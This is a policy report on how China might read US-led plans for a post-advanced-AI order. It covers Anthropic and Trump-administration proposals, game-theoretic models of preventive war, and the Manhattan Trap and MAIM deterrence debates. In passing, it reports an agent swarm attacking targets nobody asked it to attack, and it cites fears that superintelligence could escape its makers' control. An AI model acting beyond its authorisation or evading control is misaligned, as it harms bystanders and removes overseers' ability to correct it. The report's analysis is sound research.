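# How China reads plans for a US-led order after advanced AI, and the risks in its responses

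## What a US-led order after advanced AI would ask of China

Since 2024, American officials, AI executives and policy analysts have published plans for the period after AI becomes far more capable than it is today. The plans differ considerably, but in most of them the United States and its allies develop the most advanced systems first, keep their lead, and use it to set the terms of access, security and governance for other states, including China. In this report, a "US-led post-AI order" means an arrangement of this kind. It raises the question of whether Beijing would see terms proposed from such a dominant position as an offer or a threat.

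If China sees the US-led order as an offer, it may choose accommodation, accepting part of the other side's terms by joining, bargaining or holding back. It may choose escalation if it sees a threat, using economic, covert or military means that make the dispute more damaging or dangerous. It could also mix the two, for instance by negotiating over safety tests while cutting off mineral exports.

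Most of the plans concern "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. He also describes such a system as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", including in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than that.

### The proposals, from 2024 to 2026

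*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay of October 2024, is the earliest of these plans and states the bargain most openly. It proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own chip supply, build quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment until it held a clear lead, perhaps only a temporary one. The coalition would turn part of that lead into military superiority. It would also share the benefits of powerful AI with any country that supported it and its promotion of democracy, so that the holdouts became increasingly isolated and eventually found it better to accept the same deal. China would have to stop competing with the democracies and accept that they are stronger. In return, it would get the medicine and economic growth, and avoid a fight it could expect to lose. Amodei also hoped for AI tools that would help dissidents and that dictators could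 not block, and the Communist Party would probably give those tools more weight than the offer of medicine.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which is government policy, aims to speed up American AI development and sell American chips, models and software as a package to allies and partners. It also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls, which limit foreign sales of goods such as advanced chips, and for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that write AI standards. China would lose customers, computing power and some of its influence over standards, and the plan offers it nothing in exchange. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that month that the United States tighten its controls and make itself the "AI partner of choice" for undecided countries (CNAS, 2025).

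Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, applies this thinking to supply chains. Its members, including Japan and South Korea, cooperate on critical minerals, energy, chipmaking and data centres so that no hostile supplier can cut them off. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, is fairly clearly the supplier they have in mind. If the coalition succeeds, China will lose much of the leverage its minerals give it and, as a non-member, will be offered nothing in return.

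Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sketches two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and democracies write the rules; in the other, Chinese laboratories are nearly level and authoritarian governments shape the rules instead. To reach the first future, Anthropic wants Washington to do three things:

- close the gaps in chip controls, including smuggling and Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad
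- stop "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory harvests the answers of a rival's model through fraudulent accounts and trains its own model on them
- promote exports of American AI

None of this requires China's agreement. Under the favourable scenario, Chinese laboratories would not reach the abilities American ones have in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and Chinese AI companies would find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. China would receive dialogue on AI safety, which Anthropic supports and expects to go best when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic adds that it respects the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations, and that its concern is with authoritarian political systems. That may reassure a Chinese engineer, but it can hardly reassure the Party, which runs such a system.

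A month later, Amodei again called for a democratic coalition that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

By September Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

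The essay's third step concerns China and combines cooperation with restriction. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A mutual "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might follow. Meanwhile, the United States would continue to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and would act against distillation. He thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. China would therefore accept some form of inspection and fall further behind now, and in return, some years later, it would take part in limits that also bind American companies. This is a better offer than anything in the Action Plan, but Amodei runs a company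 and cannot commit the US government to it.

Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned mainly to principles for legislation and what Anthropic would do voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow over time.

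Washington has no single plan. The Action Plan and Pax Silica are government policy, while the entente, the 2028 paper and the call for pacing are the views of one well-connected company, Anthropic, and its chief executive, Amodei. The administration and Anthropic agree that America should lead but disagree about much else. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while the administration has at times licensed sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei wants to slow down, but Trump dismissed the idea the day after the essay appeared, saying "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, Chen's report for Reuters, quotes those remarks alongside a Chinese state tabloid's description of the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Officials in Beijing therefore have to judge an offer of cooperation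 from people who have no power to make it, while the president, who does have that power, says he intends to win.

Other American writers would offer China more or press it harder. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted the two governments to use their September 2026 talks to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) start from the premise that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, in which the United States would give up throttling in exchange for pacing. If their premise is right, it counts against every plan above that makes a lasting American lead the condition for agreement.

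### Why the proposers want the lead first

According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general worry about the misuse of AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to the fear that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach human-level AI first. Policy then aimed to slow Chinese companies as well as promote American ones.

Anthropic's first reason is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people can refuse. AI may remove the need for them. The company points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

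The second reason is military. In the 2028 paper Anthropic argues that a state could field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". It also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and chains software flaws by itself, the Party would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. Amodei goes further in his September essay, warning that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

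Anthropic argues that a close race tempts companies and governments on both sides to skip safety work, while a large lead gives democracies both time to set rules and leverage in bargaining with Beijing over AI governance and trade. As evidence that safety would suffer in a Chinese-led race, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

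Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, challenged seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the date had now moved to 2028. Ding's main objection is that even if such systems arrive on schedule, armies and economies will take much longer to absorb them. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and in the case of electricity the military effects took decades and came mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the US, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong Chinese cloud companies.

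Ding thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarianism taking hold around the world. The error resembles the old belief that the internet would spread democracy, except that this time the technology is expected to spread authoritarianism. He is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer AI. He also observes that harsher chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, especially if verifying an agreement comes to depend on features built into the chips.

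The argument about arrival dates looks weaker than it did in May. By September Amodei was reporting that AI's contribution to AI research had made progress "drastically faster" since the summer. He is an interested party, but the incidents he cites did happen. Ding gives the possibility of self-improving AI only a few sentences. His point about absorption holds up better, because an army still has to buy, test and learn to use whatever the laboratories produce, though a cyberattack requires much less of this than a fleet of drones does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

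Beijing's reading may depend less on whether Anthropic is right than on whether Chinese leaders believe it is. If they share Ding's view, an American lead of a year is a nuisance, and China has time to catch up. If they share Amodei's, the same lead could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that a state can secure its preferred outcomes against any rival and keep that position. Anthropic does not say that it wants this. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes a continuing contest. But its good scenario includes an "overwhelming AI advantage" and a cycle in which the lead and the coalition strengthen each other, so a Chinese planner could understandably miss the difference between that scenario and a decisive strategic advantage.

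This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Amodei wants a wider US lead partly because he fears Chinese drones. A Chinese general with the same fear of American drones would see that lead as the danger, and Bauschard suggests that China could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out.

### How large the lead is now

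ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese models were about six to seven months behind the best American ones. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, put the gap at six to nine months in an interview that year for Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

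Both also estimate how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American models. ChinaTalk estimates 13 to 14 months and Chhabra around 18. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, to "distillation", because Chinese laboratories also benefit from published research, proven efficiency tricks and stolen secrets. These larger figures are less reliable than the present gap because they describe a situation nobody has observed. But they show where Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months comes from, since on either estimate cutting off the drafting would be enough to reach the lower end.

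The other part of the gap is in chips. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that China invests heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and meaningfully lags only in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The size of the lead also explains why Amodei's call for cooperation comes with restrictions. He writes that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over Chinese projects. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, regards this condition as saber-rattling from someone with no business making foreign policy. On present estimates, the lead allows for a slowdown of six to nine months, but Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" of safety work. Without Chinese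 agreement, the US can gain the remaining time only by setting China further back, so the plan relies on the chip controls and they are hard to trade away.

ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that the United States could impose some regulation on its own companies without first putting pressure on China or reaching an agreement with it. If Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones, they slow down when the American ones do. Suppose that following saves them six months, and that American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. The Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. Limits on American computing power, however, would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

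The number of months by which one country leads another in AI is a poor measure of relative power. A country may have the best model while its rival uses AI in more factories and vehicles, so Bauschard is right to ask which capability the lead is in and whether the other side can counter it.

### Who would answer for China

Xi Jinping would make the final decision on any serious offer or confrontation. He is general secretary of the Communist Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Politburo Standing Committee, seven men including Xi, is the Party's highest regular decision-making body. Purges since 2023 have removed most of the generals whom the Party appointed to the Military Commission in 2022. It is unclear whether the military advice Xi now hears is more cautious or just more agreeable.

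Below them, several ministries would shape the response. The foreign ministry negotiates and makes most of the public statements, but it has less influence than its visibility suggests. The commerce ministry runs China's export controls, including those on rare earths, so it has the most readily usable means of economic retaliation. The Ministry of State Security handles espionage and counter-espionage. It would probably assess how close American laboratories are to powerful AI, and would take part in any covert attempt to steal or disrupt their work.

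Outsiders see very little of how these bodies make decisions. The Party publishes short summaries of some Politburo meetings but no record of votes or disagreements, and it keeps the archives of recent decades closed. Outside analysts cannot say whether anyone has briefed Xi on the entente or the 2028 paper, or whether he thinks powerful AI is two years away or twenty. Foreign ministry statements show what the government wants others to hear. Editorials in state newspapers are weaker evidence even of that, because their editors have some latitude and domestic readers to please. Analysts have to infer what leaders believe from these texts and from what China has done under comparable pressure, and the two are not always consistent.

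## Why a state might act before its rival gains a decisive advantage

Even if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American lead in AI could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, that belief alone would not give them a reason to fight. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is normally a settlement both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational, self-interested leaders still sometimes fail to reach one. Most recent arguments about whether China would use force against an American AI project build on his answer.

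### The commitment problem

Fearon found two main reasons. The first is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and it has an incentive to bluff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI probably makes this worse. Both sides could enter a confrontation expecting to win, because satellites can count missiles but nobody has a reliable way to measure a rival's AI, and a government may not know that the other side has already broken into its networks.

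The second reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot credibly promise not to use the power it will have later. It works like this:

1. Two states are bargaining, and neither will accept less than it could get by fighting.
2. Both can see that one of them will soon be much stronger.
3. Once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and the other will have to agree, because by then a war would go worse for it.
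4. The rising state can promise today not to do this. But no authority stands above the two states to enforce the promise, and when the time comes the stronger state will gain by breaking it.
5. The declining state therefore compares war now, on today's odds, with a peace whose terms will get worse. If war looks better, it attacks.

The rising state may have no hostile plans. In Fearon's account, its growth alone does not cause war, because a neighbour that could rely on the rising state's promise not to exploit its new strength would let it grow. *Preventive action* is harm done to a rival now, from sabotage to war, to stop it from becoming stronger later. Strictly, a pre-emptive attack is one against a rival that seems about to strike, but writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies both of Fearon's reasons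 to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of "pre-emptive" war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

The game theorist Robert Powell (2006) worried that "commitment problem" was becoming a catch-all label, since states can never fully bind themselves and yet are usually at peace. He showed that the same mechanism underlies the three kinds of commitment problem Fearon had described: preventive war, attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that themselves change the balance of power. In each case, power shifts so much and so quickly that the rising state cannot concede enough now to make up for what the other state will lose later.

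Advanced chips belong to the third kind. They are probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing, but more chips would also make China a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the argument easier to judge. Each year, the United States and China divide a stake worth 1, which stands for everything they dispute. China values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now (0.9 is the discount factor), so a fixed share every year from now on is worth that share divided by 1 − 0.9, or ten times the share. China loses 1 by going to war, and the war settles the division for good. China would win a share of 0.4 if it fought today, but only 0.1 if it fought after an American breakthrough in AI.

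- Fighting now is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 3.
- Fighting after the breakthrough is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) − 1 = 0.

After the breakthrough, war would bring China nothing, so Washington can keep the peace without giving it anything. Any compensation therefore has to come this year, and the most Washington can give is the whole stake. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to China, and China fights because war now is worth more.

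Washington would much prefer peace. Even after giving up a full year's stake, it could expect a payoff of 9 from peace and at most 6 from war. But it has nothing more to give now, and China has no reason to believe it would give more later.

China's choice depends on the size of the shift. If the breakthrough cut its prospects in a war from 0.4 to only 0.33, fighting later would still be worth 2.3, and Washington could offer a peace worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 3.07, which China would accept. China would prefer to fight now only if the breakthrough cut its prospects below about 0.32.

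China would also be unsure what would happen. Let *x* be the chance that the breakthrough is real and that the United States would use it against China. If not, China's position stays as it is today, worth 3. The best peace on offer is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *x*), or 3.7 − 2.7*x*, which falls below 3 when *x* exceeds about 0.26.

The value of *x* depends on how likely Chinese leaders think a decisive breakthrough is and how likely they think the United States would be to use it against them. Suppose they put the chance of a breakthrough at one half. If they think it 60% likely that the United States would use it against them, *x* is 0.30 and they fight. At 40%, *x* is 0.20 and they do not, even though their view of the technology is the same. A US record of coercion or broken promises could therefore matter even to leaders who care only about power, because it is evidence of what Washington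 would do.

The figure of 0.26 also depends on Washington giving China everything for a year. If Washington gave China only 0.4 this year, China would fight once *x* passed about 0.04. Under most of the American plans, China would have to fall further behind first and would receive rewards afterwards, if any. This is the wrong order for a commitment problem, because Washington would have to deliver the rewards when it has least need to.

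What counts most heavily against an attack is its cost. If war costs China more than 1, then fighting after the breakthrough would be worse than giving in, so China would give in and get nothing. Fighting now also becomes less attractive:

| Cost of war to China | Value of fighting now | China fights if *x* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| 3 or more | 1 or less | never |

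If China's expected losses from a war exceed 3, it has no reason to attack, even if it is certain that the breakthrough is real and that America will use it against China. A nuclear exchange would cause far greater losses. If those losses were 20, twice the value of the entire stake for all time, a one-in-ten chance of an exchange would add 2 to the expected losses from war, which is enough to remove the incentive to attack.

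The table may understate the risk of war because it assumes that the worst outcome for China is to get nothing. Leaders who expected to be overthrown might regard their fall as much worse than that. If they valued it at −5, waiting would be worth 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, and they would attack unless the expected loss from war exceeded 7.5. They would then accept roughly a one-in-three chance of nuclear exchange. Whether the Party thinks its rule is at stake, or only its influence, therefore matters more than small changes in the odds.

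The model also makes war look more attractive by assuming that it settles the matter permanently. An attack on an AI project would more likely delay it. Suppose the attack reduces China's payoff by 1 and postpones the breakthrough by five years, during which China keeps its 0.4 a year, and that China gets nothing afterwards. After discounting, attacking is worth only about 0.64 to China, less than the 1 that Washington can offer. The delay would have to last seven years for an attack to be the better choice. A shorter delay makes sense if China loses very little by attacking, or if it can use the time to catch up.

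### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the best-known application of this argument to AI. Its title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a similar project for AI. Katzke and Futerman think anyone in favour of racing to superintelligence must believe that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then apply the same beliefs to the country that is behind. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps hoping to keep the attack and the resulting war limited.

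China could instead steal the research. Katzke and Futerman think this leaves the United States with a dilemma: if Chinese spies can get the models, it loses the lead it is racing for, and if they can't, China's remaining option is force.

They allow three reasons why China might not act first. China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, the United States might manage to keep its project secret, or China might think it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself. They reject the first, arguing that Washington would have no reason to race against a country that was not racing. But the American plans give other reasons for wanting a lead, including the threat of repression and cyberattacks by a China that is merely competent at AI, so the United States could well be racing against a rival that does not think it is in a race to superintelligence. Their case against the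 second possibility is stronger, since outsiders can see data centres, power use and chip orders.

The third way out bears on current policy. China is close enough behind the United States that its leaders can hope to catch up or at least follow, and Anthropic wants to widen the gap. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a wider gap would make the United States safer from a Chinese breakthrough but would also remove one of China's reasons to wait.

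Katzke and Futerman think the race can be avoided, though. They argue that both countries should fear even winning, because a system able to defeat any army might escape its makers' control, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. They therefore call the race a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine, so even rough verification would be enough.

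That result depends on the figure of 2 for winning alone. If the figure were 9, each side would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Judging by his remarks about winning, Trump would presumably put the figure above 10. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a set of game models for the RAND Corporation, also finds that risks both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation. How large those risks are is a technical question that can't be answered with game theory.

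In the trust dilemma, the two players are also equals who choose between the same options. But a country that cannot win the race gives up less by holding back, and has more reason to look for ways to slow its rival.

As evidence of how states might behave, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game on the AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. I would not put much weight on this, since players in a war game don't suffer the consequences of a real war.

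### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Other writers hope that the same danger could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises MAIM as a situation in which rivals would answer any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. If every government expected this, none would make the bid.

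For that to work, each side has to be able to see what the other is building and to damage it. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says both conditions probably hold today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Security at the laboratories would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting in Chinese and American intelligence. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

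Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has set the argument out most clearly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides it into three premises and gives his own credence in each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
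3. If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

On the first premise, he expects China to watch American laboratories closely and to notice if AI begins to speed up its own development. But if progress is too fast, China may notice too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be dangerous. Chinese leaders may also doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence at all, which would have to be checked against their own writings.

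The second premise depends largely on trust. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and he finds it hard to imagine a promise made now that would bind it once it no longer feared anyone. However, even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation it could win might still do it serious harm.

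China might not act early. It would fear retaliation, and it may expect to copy American advances quickly enough that it never falls far behind. It would also have no obvious moment to act, because a country can add computing power gradually, unlike a nuclear launch, and never give its rival a clear reason to attack on one day rather than the next. Delaney replies that vague limits can deter too, and that China could make its limits known by starting with small acts of sabotage. That assumes Washington would see a small act as a warning rather than the start of a larger attack.

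On the third, he thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. But hawks might prevail, or the United States might not believe Chinese threats or might move its data centres somewhere harder to attack. He thinks a deal is more likely if China also offers to limit its own AI.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney takes the premises as "largely independent", but multiplying them does not require independence because he states the second and third as conditional on the ones before. However, the premises affect one another. As Delaney says, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate, and Washington may decide not to race if it expects that China would act and that it would back down itself. Modest changes in the inputs also change the result substantially. Lowering each probability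 by ten percentage points gives 15%, and raising each by ten gives 39%.

The 25% is also the chance that the threat works and American development slows. Other combinations of the same estimates are more useful for judging the risk of escalation. The first two premises together give a 42% chance of effective Chinese action against American AI. In about 17% of cases, China acts and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to lead to war. Failed sabotage would add to these figures, since Delaney counts only sabotage that causes six months' delay. The estimates are one analyst's considered guesses, not based on frequency data, and 42% looks high given how much China would be risking.

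### The case against expecting an attack

Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the US government, have made the strongest objections. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of them, argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither is likely to have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially when there is no clear threshold for starting one.

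This is a better argument against a bombing campaign than against covert sabotage, which needs fewer targets and can be stopped and restarted. But sabotage delays the rival less, and a delay of a few months matters little unless it changes who gains a decisive advantage first.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also for RAND, Burdette and Demelash identify the variables that create pressure for preventive war and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people in many domains. Rendall and colleagues cite this work when they say it is hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A data centre doesn't look like a missile base, and most of its work is commercial.

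The newsletter Import AI summarizes the later version of the study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants governments to take the technology seriously, because warnings that might persuade Beijing to negotiate over superintelligence could also persuade it that waiting is too dangerous.

Thirty years after his article, Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that AI will let one state take large amounts of territory from another that has nuclear weapons, because a state that can still destroy some of its enemy's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's drones are. To disarm China, an American president would need an enormous number of things to go right at once, in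 an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. China could respond with decoys, random movements and command networks with no outside connections. Like Ding, Fearon expects armies to be slow to absorb new weapons.

Applied to the worked example, Fearon's argument implies that China's prospects after the breakthrough would not fall anywhere near 0.1. If they stayed above about 0.32, Washington could secure peace through concessions and China would have no reason to fight. His argument seems right for the next several years, because it rests on features of nuclear forces that already exist. It is less secure against full superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

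Even if Fearon is right, Chinese leaders may not agree with him. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so fear of a disarming strike could be enough to provoke preventive action. The contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. Powell's mechanism gives another reason to prefer a slower shift in power, since it leaves more time for compensation, but a slow shift is also dangerous if nobody can measure it.

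Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, take a position between these. They give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence is a weaker reason for doubt than it was a year ago, now that leading companies say publicly that their systems help build their successors.

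They also think a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be more likely to end in war if an AI race were under way. This is easier to believe than an attack on American data centres in peacetime. If China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, the attacker would have suffered much of the harm that war brings, and striking AI facilities would add less to it.

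### What China might do

Open war is only the most extreme of the risky responses. They include:

- hurried deployment, in which China puts its own AI into military or government service before testing it properly, or leaves more decisions in a crisis to machines
- espionage against American laboratories, to copy their models and to find out how far ahead they are
- economic retaliation, such as cutting off materials that American chipmakers and their suppliers need
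- covert sabotage of AI projects, by cyber or physical means
- military pressure elsewhere, above all around Taiwan
- open attack on AI facilities, with conventional or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons

The argument for preventive action applies to the whole list, but the case against it is strongest for the last items. Espionage costs little, already happens, and helps China whether or not superintelligence is near. Hurried deployment requires no hostile intent and may be the hardest to prevent. Sabotage is more tempting than open attack because the victim may be unable to prove who did it. For the same reason, threats of retaliation are less likely to deter it, and the victim may blame the wrong country. Each step could also lead to the next. For instance, the United States might respond to a theft by closing off its laboratories, and China might then conclude that it could no longer keep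 up.

The United States could have preventive motives too. A RAND paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* raises the questions of how a country would respond if its rival seemed about to win the race, and how the winner would respond to challenges to its new position. If the United States had the lead and expected to lose it, it would face the same calculation as China, and Chinese leaders would have to allow for that.

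A peacetime Chinese attack on American AI facilities seems unlikely while China remains within a year of the leaders and can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would become more likely if the gap widened quickly, if American AI were visibly improving itself, and if Beijing thought Washington meant to end Communist Party rule.

Theory can show which beliefs would make an attack attractive, but not which of them Chinese leaders hold. China's behaviour so far does not settle the question either. Rendall and colleagues observe that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. This would make equal sense if its leaders doubted that superintelligence was coming, expected to catch up in time, trusted their nuclear weapons to protect them whatever happened, or had decided to keep quiet about their fears.

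## What Chinese officials, scholars and military writers say

Chinese writing on AI helps somewhat in choosing between those explanations. Officials, military engineers, professors and writers for state newspapers discuss American AI for different readers and with different amounts of freedom. Nearly all write that the United States is practising *containment*, the official Chinese term for a US policy of holding back China's development and influence. They agree much less about whether superintelligence is coming, and believing that it is would give China a reason for preventive action.

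### The order Beijing proposes

Xi put forward China's principles for governing AI in October 2023, the same week Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of social systems protects China, since it gives a one-party state the same claim to advanced AI as a democracy. Countries would decide by consensus, developing countries would have a larger say, and the United Nations would discuss setting up an institution to govern AI.

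The ministry doesn't name the United States, but it is fairly clearly rejecting US practices. It opposes ideological dividing lines, "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Export controls fit that description, as do the entente and Pax Silica, which came later. The ministry also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. That would rule out the tools for dissidents that Amodei said a year later he hoped for.

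The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out a few days after the Trump administration's similarly named plan. Most of its 13 points concern growth. It asks governments to remove technology barriers, share data and open-source software, and help poorer countries build data centres. The UN would be the main channel for governance. On safety, Beijing asks for risk assessments, emergency plans and shared information about threats, and suggests that the leading AI countries build platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. But the plan would not let foreign inspectors into laboratories or cap what companies may build.

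In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 22 of the founders are in Africa or Asia, and that Russia, Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Serbia and Belarus also joined. The organization follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony, but Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system. This is a little awkward for China's government, which three years earlier had wanted the institution discussed "within the United Nations framework".

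Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and asked other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", the usual Chinese complaint about export controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years and offered 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. The same day, China's planning agency and other departments issued a cooperation plan whose eight areas include data, computing power and open-source models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

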